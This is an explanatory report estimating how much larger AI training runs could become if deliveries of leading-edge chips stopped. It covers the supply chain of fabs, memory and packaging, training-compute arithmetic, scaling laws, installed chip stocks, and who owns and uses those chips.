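# How much larger AI training runs could become after a cutoff of leading-edge chips

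## What would a cutoff of leading-edge chips stop, and what would it leave in place?

A cutoff of leading-edge chips is a lasting stop, for any reason, in deliveries of new chips from the world's most advanced factories. Companies train AI models on these chips, and they have been able to train larger models each year largely by buying more and faster ones. A cutoff would end that source of growth, but the chips already in data centres would keep working. Their owners could pool them for one large project, run the project for longer, or move chips from other jobs such as inference, which means running a finished model. The largest training runs could therefore keep growing for a while without new hardware. How far they could grow can mostly be calculated, starting from what the chips are and where they come from.

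### The chips and their makers

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. It does the same multiplications and additions on thousands of numbers at once, which is nearly all a neural network needs, while an ordinary processor works through varied instructions a few at a time. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, originally made for video games) and Google's TPUs. According to figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia accounted for about 65% of the new computing power that the five largest designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and Google for about 22%. AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei supplied the rest.

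AI chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is misleading. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, calculates it by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Actual performance can differ noticeably from these peak rates.

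Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design accelerators but own no factories that could make them. They order them from foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs in plants called fabs. A fab prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, and the industry labels each generation of the process in nanometres. The number no longer describes the size of a feature on the chip, but a smaller number still means a newer process, which fits more transistors in the same area and uses less energy per operation. "Leading-edge" here means the 5-nanometre class and newer. Today's main accelerators all fall within it. Epoch AI places Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, Google's TPUv6 and Amazon's Trainium2 in the 5-nanometre class, and AMD's MI350 and Google's TPUv7 at 3 nanometres.

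A finished accelerator combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic very quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two. The dominant method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring because, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), conventional packaging cannot make enough connections between them.

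TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, dominates the production of logic chips. It makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Its share of all foundry revenue, including revenue from older processes, was 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan, though one in Arizona already makes 4-nanometre chips. Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre products to market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), but neither matches TSMC's volume.

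High-bandwidth memory comes from three firms. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took 50% of revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may have overtaken SK Hynix in the third quarter, according to an estimate the investment bank Bernstein made from export statistics, cited in a Korean news report by 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Either way, South Korean companies supply most of it. Packaging depends largely on Taiwanese firms. TSMC essentially controls CoWoS capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, and the Taiwanese packaging firms ASE and SPIL take some of the overflow, as SemiMedia reports.

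An accelerator needs all three components, so losing any one of them would stop production, but some have much more slack than others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most of the remaining logic went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. A disaster that destroyed half of all advanced logic capacity that year might have left accelerator output almost intact, provided AI companies outbid phone makers for the other half. The same loss in packaging would have cut accelerator output nearly in half. The slack in logic has since shrunk. CNAS found that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines have been running near or above their planned capacity since late 2025, and Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to that process.

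Nobody could replace the lost capacity quickly. A new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, and according to CNAS, customers have already reserved TSMC's 2-nanometre output through 2028.

Several kinds of events could cause a cutoff. A war over Taiwan could wreck its fabs, and a blockade could stop chips from leaving the island or cut off its fuel, nearly all of which is imported. An earthquake could also cause a cutoff, but it would have to ruin buildings and machines, since past earthquakes have stopped Taiwan's fabs for only days or weeks. Fabs also rely on single suppliers for some inputs. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and a lasting loss of its machines, spare parts and technicians would gradually disable even undamaged fabs. Some fabs might survive any of these events, and their output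 would add to the existing stock of chips.

### Stock and flow

A cutoff would stop the flow of accelerators that reach customers each year. The installed stock, which is all the accelerators in working order, would stay in place and shrink only as chips wear out.

The flow of new chips has been growing very fast. TSMC could package roughly 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, according to industry estimates that Epoch AI uses. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, puts the company's latest target at 125,000. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which means that two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year was less than a year old. Losing new deliveries would therefore have a large effect soon after a cutoff.

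Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the world starts with 10 million H100-equivalents and adds 20 million in the first year, tripling the stock. After that, the stock could keep tripling, spending on chips could stay flat, or deliveries could stop.

| End of year | Stock keeps tripling | Flat spending | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 million | 30 million | 30 million |
| 2 | 90 million | 56 million | 30 million |
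| 3 | 270 million | 90 million | 30 million |

The middle column adds the assumption that the same money buys 30% more computing power each year, which is roughly the historical rate that Epoch AI reports. The yearly delivery then rises from 20 million to 26 million and then to about 34 million, with no increase in spending.

So a plateau in spending is much milder than a cutoff. It may also be more likely, since spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching a trillion dollars a year and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that its rapid growth will continue past 2026. But Epoch also points out that flat spending can keep enlarging the stock of chips for years. In the example, the stock still triples between the first year and the third. A shortage is milder still. AI companies cannot buy as many chips as they want in 2026, but the flow of new chips is larger than ever.

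The cutoff has a growth-rate effect, meaning that it changes how fast the stock of chips keeps growing. One year after the cutoff, the stock is a third of what it would have been, after two years a ninth, and after three a twenty-seventh. A level effect, by contrast, is a one-time change in a quantity's size. Using the same numbers, if a fire destroyed a third of the chips at the end of the first year and the stock then went back to tripling annually, it would be 20, 60 and 180 million chips in successive years instead of 30, 90 and 270 million. The stock would be permanently a third smaller, but it would grow as fast as before and reach any given size only four or five months late.

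Most of what chip owners could do in response would have only a level effect, meaning that it would enlarge the largest training run once but not keep it growing. If that run uses a tenth of the 30 million H100-equivalents and its owners then arrange to use a fifth, it doubles from 3 million to 6 million. It then stays at that size unless they get a larger share, and doubling it again would take two-fifths. Headroom is the factor by which the largest run could still grow without new chips. According to Epoch AI's figures, which are sparse after early 2025, the training compute of the largest language models has risen four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, a headroom of ten would equal about a year and a half of ordinary growth.

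The stock of working chips would keep growing after the fabs stopped, because chips take months to get from the fab to a working data centre. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies leave the fab roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipment. The chips must then be installed, which the cloud company CoreWeave said took it about three months in May 2025 and a matter of weeks by the end of that year. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if the usual delay between sale and operation was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two. If sales had ended then, the working stock would still have grown by roughly a quarter to two-thirds.

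How many unfinished chips would still be delivered depends on what causes the cutoff. If an earthquake ruined only the fabs, packaging plants could finish the dies they already had. A blockade would strand those dies, since most of the packaging plants are on the same island as the fabs.

### The arithmetic of a training run

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, step by step, until it fits its training data. The cost of doing so is its training compute, which developers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. For any run on identical chips,

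**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Peak speed is the number of FLOP per second that a chip could perform if nothing held it up. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful training arithmetic. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and hardware failures interrupt the run.

Take 100,000 H100s. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, that is, when every number takes up 16 binary digits. Let utilisation be 30% and let the run last 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

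100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The equation is true by definition, so any doubt is about the numbers that go into it. Because the factors multiply, modest gains in several of them produce a large gain overall. Doubling the number of chips, doubling the length of the run and raising utilisation from 30% to 45% would increase training compute sixfold, to about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. All three changes are possible without new chips, since the 100,000 H100s in the example are less than 1% of the stock that was running at the end of 2025.

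A cutoff freezes the total number of chips and the peak speed of the best ones, since faster generations no longer arrive. But peak speed also depends on the number format, and an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A developer still training in 16 bits could therefore roughly double its peak speed by changing its software. Many of the major AI companies may have already done this, since Epoch AI understands that they make wide use of 8-bit formats in training.

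The other factors can still grow, within limits. A single run can use a larger share of the chips, up to all of them. Utilisation can rise, but from 30% it could only slightly more than triple, even with perfect engineering. The equation sets no limit on training time, but each doubling adds twice as many days as the one before. Going from 100 days to 200 adds 100 days, while going from 400 to 800 adds 400 and makes the run more than two years long.

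The equation does not include algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. A cutoff would not stop researchers from finding methods that get the same result with fewer FLOP, but they would have to test those methods on a fixed stock of chips that everyone else also wanted to use.

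## How does AI capability depend on training compute?

Models trained with more compute can do more, but each further gain requires more compute than the last. The usual assumption is that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, so every tenfold increase adds about the same amount of capability. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP would help about as much as going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, but would require ten times as much additional compute. How much a frozen stock of chips would matter depends heavily on this assumption, which is based on curves that researchers have fitted to past models.

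### Scaling laws

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan found that loss falls as a power law of compute: each tenfold increase lowered it by the same percentage, about 11% in their data. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more detailed formula:

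**loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants. One of them, E, is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer can spend a fixed budget on a larger model or on more text. Hoffmann's team got the lowest loss by increasing both at about the same rate.

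However, loss is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's losses and proposed loss as a common measure for AI developers. Kaplan (2026), now at Anthropic, agreed in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for outputs that score well. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904. Yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Kaplan's figures in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Researchers who want to know the effect of compute therefore have to compare it with capability rather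 than loss.

### Capability against the logarithm of compute

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, measure capability more directly, but each covers a narrow range of difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many of them into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and assume that

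**score = σ(steepness × (capability − difficulty))**

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They put neither release dates nor training compute into the fit, and the resulting capabilities still rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute.

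That line combines the effects of more compute and better algorithms, since newer models usually have both. To separate them, Ho and colleagues looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same training recipe at several sizes, so compute varied while the algorithms stayed fixed. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 units of capability, a bit more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But the estimate comes from only four models per generation, and it varies from 0.28 to 0.46.

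Task length gives a more tangible measure. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent completes half the time. Horizons doubled about every 218 days from 2019 to early 2025. They also agree fairly well with the benchmark scale: in Ho and colleagues' data, a straight line relates capability to the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, and 1 would be perfect.)

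Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared horizons directly with compute in Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They estimated that ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They fitted one slope to 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, with an R² of 0.906. The R² rose to 0.949 when they adjusted for differences in the ratio of training text to model size, which arise because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text. The evidence is weaker than the high R² suggests, because they inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and the curve flattens somewhat at the top.

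Reinforcement learning needs evidence of its own. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, but later stages can now consume a significant amount. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They found that scores follow an S-curve against the logarithm of compute:

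**score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)**

C is the compute spent, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. The middle of the curve is nearly straight, as the logarithmic assumption requires, but the end flattens at a ceiling, which was higher for larger models.

Most training runs stop well before the S-curve flattens. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a logarithmic line and reports an average R² above 0.99 for both. Both predicted mathematics scores reliably at up to twice the compute used for the fit, with more error in coding and planning. This is limited evidence about what happens after a tenfold increase.

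### A simple model of progress

All this suggests a simple model:

**capability = a + b × log(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)**

Here a and b are constants, and the product in the brackets is effective compute. An improvement in algorithms that achieves the same result with a third of the FLOP counts as a tripling of compute.

Multiplying training compute by a factor M adds b × log M to capability, regardless of the run's original size. If compute grows by a factor g every year, capability rises linearly, by b × log g per year. Pooling chips for a larger run therefore raises capability once, while steady deliveries of new chips sustain its growth rate.

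Suppose that training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×. Effective compute then grows 15× a year, and the share of progress that comes from compute is

log 5 / (log 5 + log 3) = 1.61 / (1.61 + 1.10) ≈ 59%

If training compute stopped growing and nothing else changed, capability would keep rising at 41% of its old pace.

Both growth rates are uncertain. Fivefold growth is the top of the historical range, and companies may not be keeping it up. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the recent growth in spending on compute at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI, although a dollar also buys more computing power each year. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ far more. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives a best guess of 10× a year and a range of 2× to 50×. The share of progress that comes from compute changes accordingly:

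| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | If compute grows 5× a year | If compute grows 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 70% | 61% |
| 3× | 59% | 50% |
| 10× | 41% | 32% |
| 50× | 29% | 22% |

The 59% is therefore an illustration, and anything from a quarter to 70% is defensible. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that compute supplied a little under half of the gain. The best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and about 0.3 of that would have remained with training compute held fixed. Their range for the 0.3 figure is 0.1 to 0.5 units, which covers most of the span from 0 to 0.55.

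### Why a cutoff might not show at first

After a cutoff, developers could keep enlarging their runs until they had used up the headroom. If runs keep growing 5× a year, a headroom of M lasts

ln M / ln 5 years

which is 1.4 years for a headroom of 10 and 2.9 years for 100. With growth of 3× a year, the same headroom would last 2.1 or 4.2 years.

Until then, progress in the model is the same as it would have been without the cutoff. The table below shows how far capability would advance after the cutoff, measured in years of progress at the old pace. It assumes growth of 5× in compute and 3× in algorithmic efficiency, and assumes that algorithms keep improving at that rate.

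| Years since cutoff | No headroom | Headroom of 10 | Headroom of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

With a headroom of 100, the cutoff would have almost no visible effect on capabilities after three years. After five years, capabilities would be more than a year behind the old trend and falling behind by another 0.6 years every year. Each additional factor of ten in headroom eventually gives capabilities a constant lead of about 0.85 years over where they would otherwise be.

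Even after the slope changed, people would need time to notice. Ho and colleagues tested on simulated data how quickly their method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress. Detection usually took two to three months, but the method raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no change. They did not test slowdowns, which could be harder to detect because companies release record-breaking models less often when progress is slow.

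Capability might also not follow the smooth path. A company that expected the cutoff to last might pool all the chips it could get for one very large training run. Capability would then jump ahead of the old trend before falling behind it. If chip owners instead used their chips to serve customers, the slowdown would begin immediately.

### Forecasts under slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues have published the most explicit forecast of what slower compute growth would do, and it is gloomier than the simple model. They assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that compute for experiments is what limits them. In their model,

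growth of horizon = slope × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

and, after a period of adjustment, algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, everything on the right-hand side is proportional to the growth of compute. Halve that growth, and the horizon grows half as fast. With no growth at all, algorithmic progress would gradually fade too, instead of carrying on at 41% of the old pace.

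They then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI agents reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute had kept to its earlier trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because agents reach the easier ones before the slowdown starts. Similarly, a cutoff would not delay milestones that agents could reach within the headroom.

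The dates that Whitfill and colleagues projected are outdated. They started from a doubling time of seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* reports METR's later estimate of about 3.5 months for recent models. The proportional link between compute growth and horizon growth matters more than the dates, and it depends on the assumption that compute for experiments is the only bottleneck. Adding human researchers to the model changed the result only slightly, with halved compute growth slowing horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assume from the start that AI systems could not speed up research enough to make up for scarce chips. In its original paper, METR expected a milder outcome, in which limits on compute slow horizon growth "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms partly compensates.

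Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores on Epoch's index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year of the best open models. So roughly half of the progress would have continued even if pretraining had not improved. This result does not translate directly to a cutoff. Developers could spend more compute on reinforcement learning during the 18 months studied, which a cutoff would eventually prevent. But after a cutoff they could still lower their pretraining loss with better algorithms and data.

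### Where the assumption is weak

The hardest problem in estimating how capability depends on training compute is that compute and algorithms improved together, so many ways of dividing the capability gains between them fit the same history. Comparing models within a family that shares a training recipe helps, but there are few such families and they give different estimates. The Llama 2 models imply that algorithmic efficiency grows 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 models imply 20×.

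Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of data and training recipes by training small models on every combination of recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. With compute held at 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9× a year. This is well below most other estimates, but the experiment left out reinforcement learning and used less than a millionth of the compute of a frontier training run.

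The low figure may also reflect the fact that some algorithms help more at larger scale, which the simple model leaves out. Ho's essay describes a comparison between the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern is common, part of the progress that researchers credit to better algorithms came from scaling up a few of them. A freeze on compute would remove that part too, so the 59% would be too low. However, the evidence comes from very small training runs, and Ho warns against relying too much on one paper.

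The slope has also changed. The best score on Epoch's index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links the change to reasoning models, which made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Three of the four measures in that analysis sped up, and all three focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. A constant b fitted to older models may therefore understate how much compute improves capability in those fields today, and may provide little information about other fields.

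But a one-time gain can look like a steeper trend while it lasts. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining in scale, and that once it had caught up, the lasting effect would be to bring the longer trend forward by less than a year. The recent drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss may also be a one-time gain. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suspects that within a few months OpenAI applied two years of accumulated research and compute it had not yet used for pretraining. If so, the loss should fall more slowly again even without a cutoff.

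Capability is also hard to measure, partly because benchmarks saturate. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. The last few points are therefore almost useless for measuring how much better the newer model is. Epoch's index avoids this problem by adding harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on old ones, but the size of its units then depends on the S-shaped function its designers chose.

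A steady rise on the index also need not mean steady gains in what people care about. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI, so a steady rise in points meant exponential growth in the length of tasks AI could complete. The returns to compute can therefore look much larger when plotted as time horizon than as index points.

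The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that agents solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more compute during the test. The simple model counts only training compute, so it leaves out this way of improving results. A cutoff would restrict this compute too.

Finally, particular abilities can appear suddenly even when average progress is steady. This is partly because of the S-shaped function. A model well below a benchmark's difficulty scores close to zero, and a modest gain in capability can then take it most of the way to the top. Researchers also cannot say in advance how capable a model must be to do well on a given benchmark. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics near 0.76, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). *OpenAI Shares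 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A chip cutoff that held models at a loss of 0.80 would have looked almost the same on a chart as one that held them at 0.76, but it might have delayed those mathematical results by years.

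## How many AI chips are installed, who uses them and how long would they last?

By the end of September 2026, chip designers had sold accelerators worth about 42 million H100-equivalents, and between 26 and 33 million of those were running. Nobody publishes an actual count, so these figures are extrapolated from estimates of sales up to the end of 2025, using the recent rate of growth.

### Counting chips from revenue

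Nvidia reports its revenue from computing hardware each quarter, but rarely how many chips it has shipped. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how researchers estimate shipments from that revenue. They split it between chip models, using Nvidia's comments on its earnings, and divide each part by an estimated price. In the fiscal year ending in January 2025, for example, Nvidia's revenue from computing products was $102.3 billion. Most of that came from the H100 and its successor, the H200, which cost customers around $28,000 each.

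The price is the weakest part of the calculation. Reported H100 prices range from about $20,000 to $40,000. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, so dividing its revenue by the price of a bare chip overstates the number of chips sold.

Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide one good check on Epoch AI's model. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The errors partly cancel, but a Blackwell chip counts for about two and a half H100s, so Huang's figures would add nearly a million H100-equivalents to the total.

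The evidence for other companies is thinner. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs by dividing what it thinks Google pays Broadcom, which manages their production, by a price per chip based on the cost of the parts. For Amazon, it relies mainly on a single company statement about the number of Trainium2 chips, and for Huawei, on outside analysts. Most of Epoch AI's estimates have a 90% range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Leaving out smaller chip designers makes its total too low, while counting retired chips makes it too high.

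### Bringing the count up to date

According to Voronoi's figures, roughly 4.5 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were sold in the last quarter. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, or 26% a quarter. The table applies that rate to 2026. Its last two columns assume that chips start running either one or two quarters after they are sold.

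| Quarter | Sold in the quarter (millions) | Total sold | Running, one-quarter delay | Running, two-quarter delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 4.5 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.7 | 26 | 20 | 16 |
| Q2 2026 | 7.1 | 33 | 26 | 20 |
| Q3 2026 | 9.0 | 42 | 33 | 26 |

In this projection the total grows 2.6-fold between September 2025 and September 2026. Li also reports 2.6-fold growth over one year in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, but that figure comes from the same sales data, so it is not an independent check.

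Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has been slowing, but cannot rule out chance or a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which had not yet appeared in Nvidia's reported sales by July. A slowdown would make little difference to the total. If quarterly sales had grown 2× a year instead, the September figure would be 39 million, and at 3× it would be 44 million. Errors in the 20 million starting point and in the delay before chips begin work matter more.

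### Where the chips are

The largest data centre holds only a small part of this stock. Epoch AI tracks the biggest sites with satellite images and permits. These were its figures for the top five in mid-2026, and the ones for Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta were short-range projections:

| Site | Owner | Main users | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX (xAI) | xAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,100,000 |
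| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 820,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 760,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 740,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 510,000 |

Colossus 2, in Tennessee, was still the largest data center in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It has 3–4% of the computing power running in September. All five data centers together have about 3.9 million H100-equivalents, or 15–20% of what was running mid-year. The 86 sites that Epoch AI had mapped by September hold only an estimated 44% of the world total.

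The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It grew somewhat more slowly before that. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a doubling every nine months from 2019 to 2025, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both rising 1.6× a year. After a cutoff, a site could grow only if owners moved chips there from other sites. Meta, for instance, plans to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at its Hyperion site in Louisiana by 2028. If a cutoff came before the site was full, Meta could fill the remaining space only with chips from other sites.

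Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. China's share is smaller when chips are counted by owner. Chinese companies owned 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times figure quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. That would be about 6% of all chips sold. Epoch AI's ownership data leave out smuggled chips, which may explain part of the gap. China's chips are also in smaller data centres. It has three of the 60 largest, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest, has somewhat under 80,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

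A project that pooled American AI chips could use nearly three-quarters of the world's stock, all under one government, while a Chinese project would start with a tenth or less.

### Who owns them and who uses them

Ownership of AI chips is much more concentrated than their location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. But these companies rent out much of that computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the largest models, own almost none of the chips they use.

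Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing power each leading developer was using at the end of 2025. The figure for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a rougher estimate from Epoch AI's earlier work. The shares are based on an assumed total of 16 million H100-equivalents running.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
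| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | not given | 4% |

The OpenAI estimate is the firmest. The company disclosed that the data centres it uses have a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI converted that into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases matched Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a very similar figure, 1.64 million.

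Anthropic's figure comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a competitor, so it is not an ideal source, and the figure seems high given reports that Anthropic spent only 42% as much on computing as OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it, since over half of its fleet probably consisted of Amazon's cheaper Trainium2 chips.

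It is hard to estimate what share of Google's and Meta's AI chips goes to frontier AI. Google says that about half of its AI computing serves cloud customers. Outside analysts estimate that Meta uses around half of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI describes its own range for Meta as a rough estimate based on intuition.

Together the five developers were using about 6.2 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of those running. If only 12 million were running, their share would be about half. This includes use for inference and research as well as training. The rest of the stock runs smaller developers' models, recommendation systems, image and video generators and scientific software, among other things.

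The leaders' share has probably grown since. Josh You estimates Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic has also rented all of xAI's older Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2. If Anthropic and OpenAI both quadruple their computing power in 2026, as Epoch AI thought likely in May, their combined share would rise from about 18% to 28%. A developer that already has a large share of the world's chips has less to gain from pooling the rest. So although each year of delay before a cutoff would add to the stock of chips, it could reduce how much larger training runs could become afterwards.

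### The largest known training runs

Headroom also depends on how large the biggest runs are today, which most developers no longer disclose. Meta was an exception in 2024, when it published a figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on 16,000 H100s. That was about twice what outsiders estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023. One of the largest runs with a public estimate is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Estimated training compute for record runs thus grew 25-fold in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or about 4× a year, which is at the lower end of the four- to fivefold annual trend for large language models.

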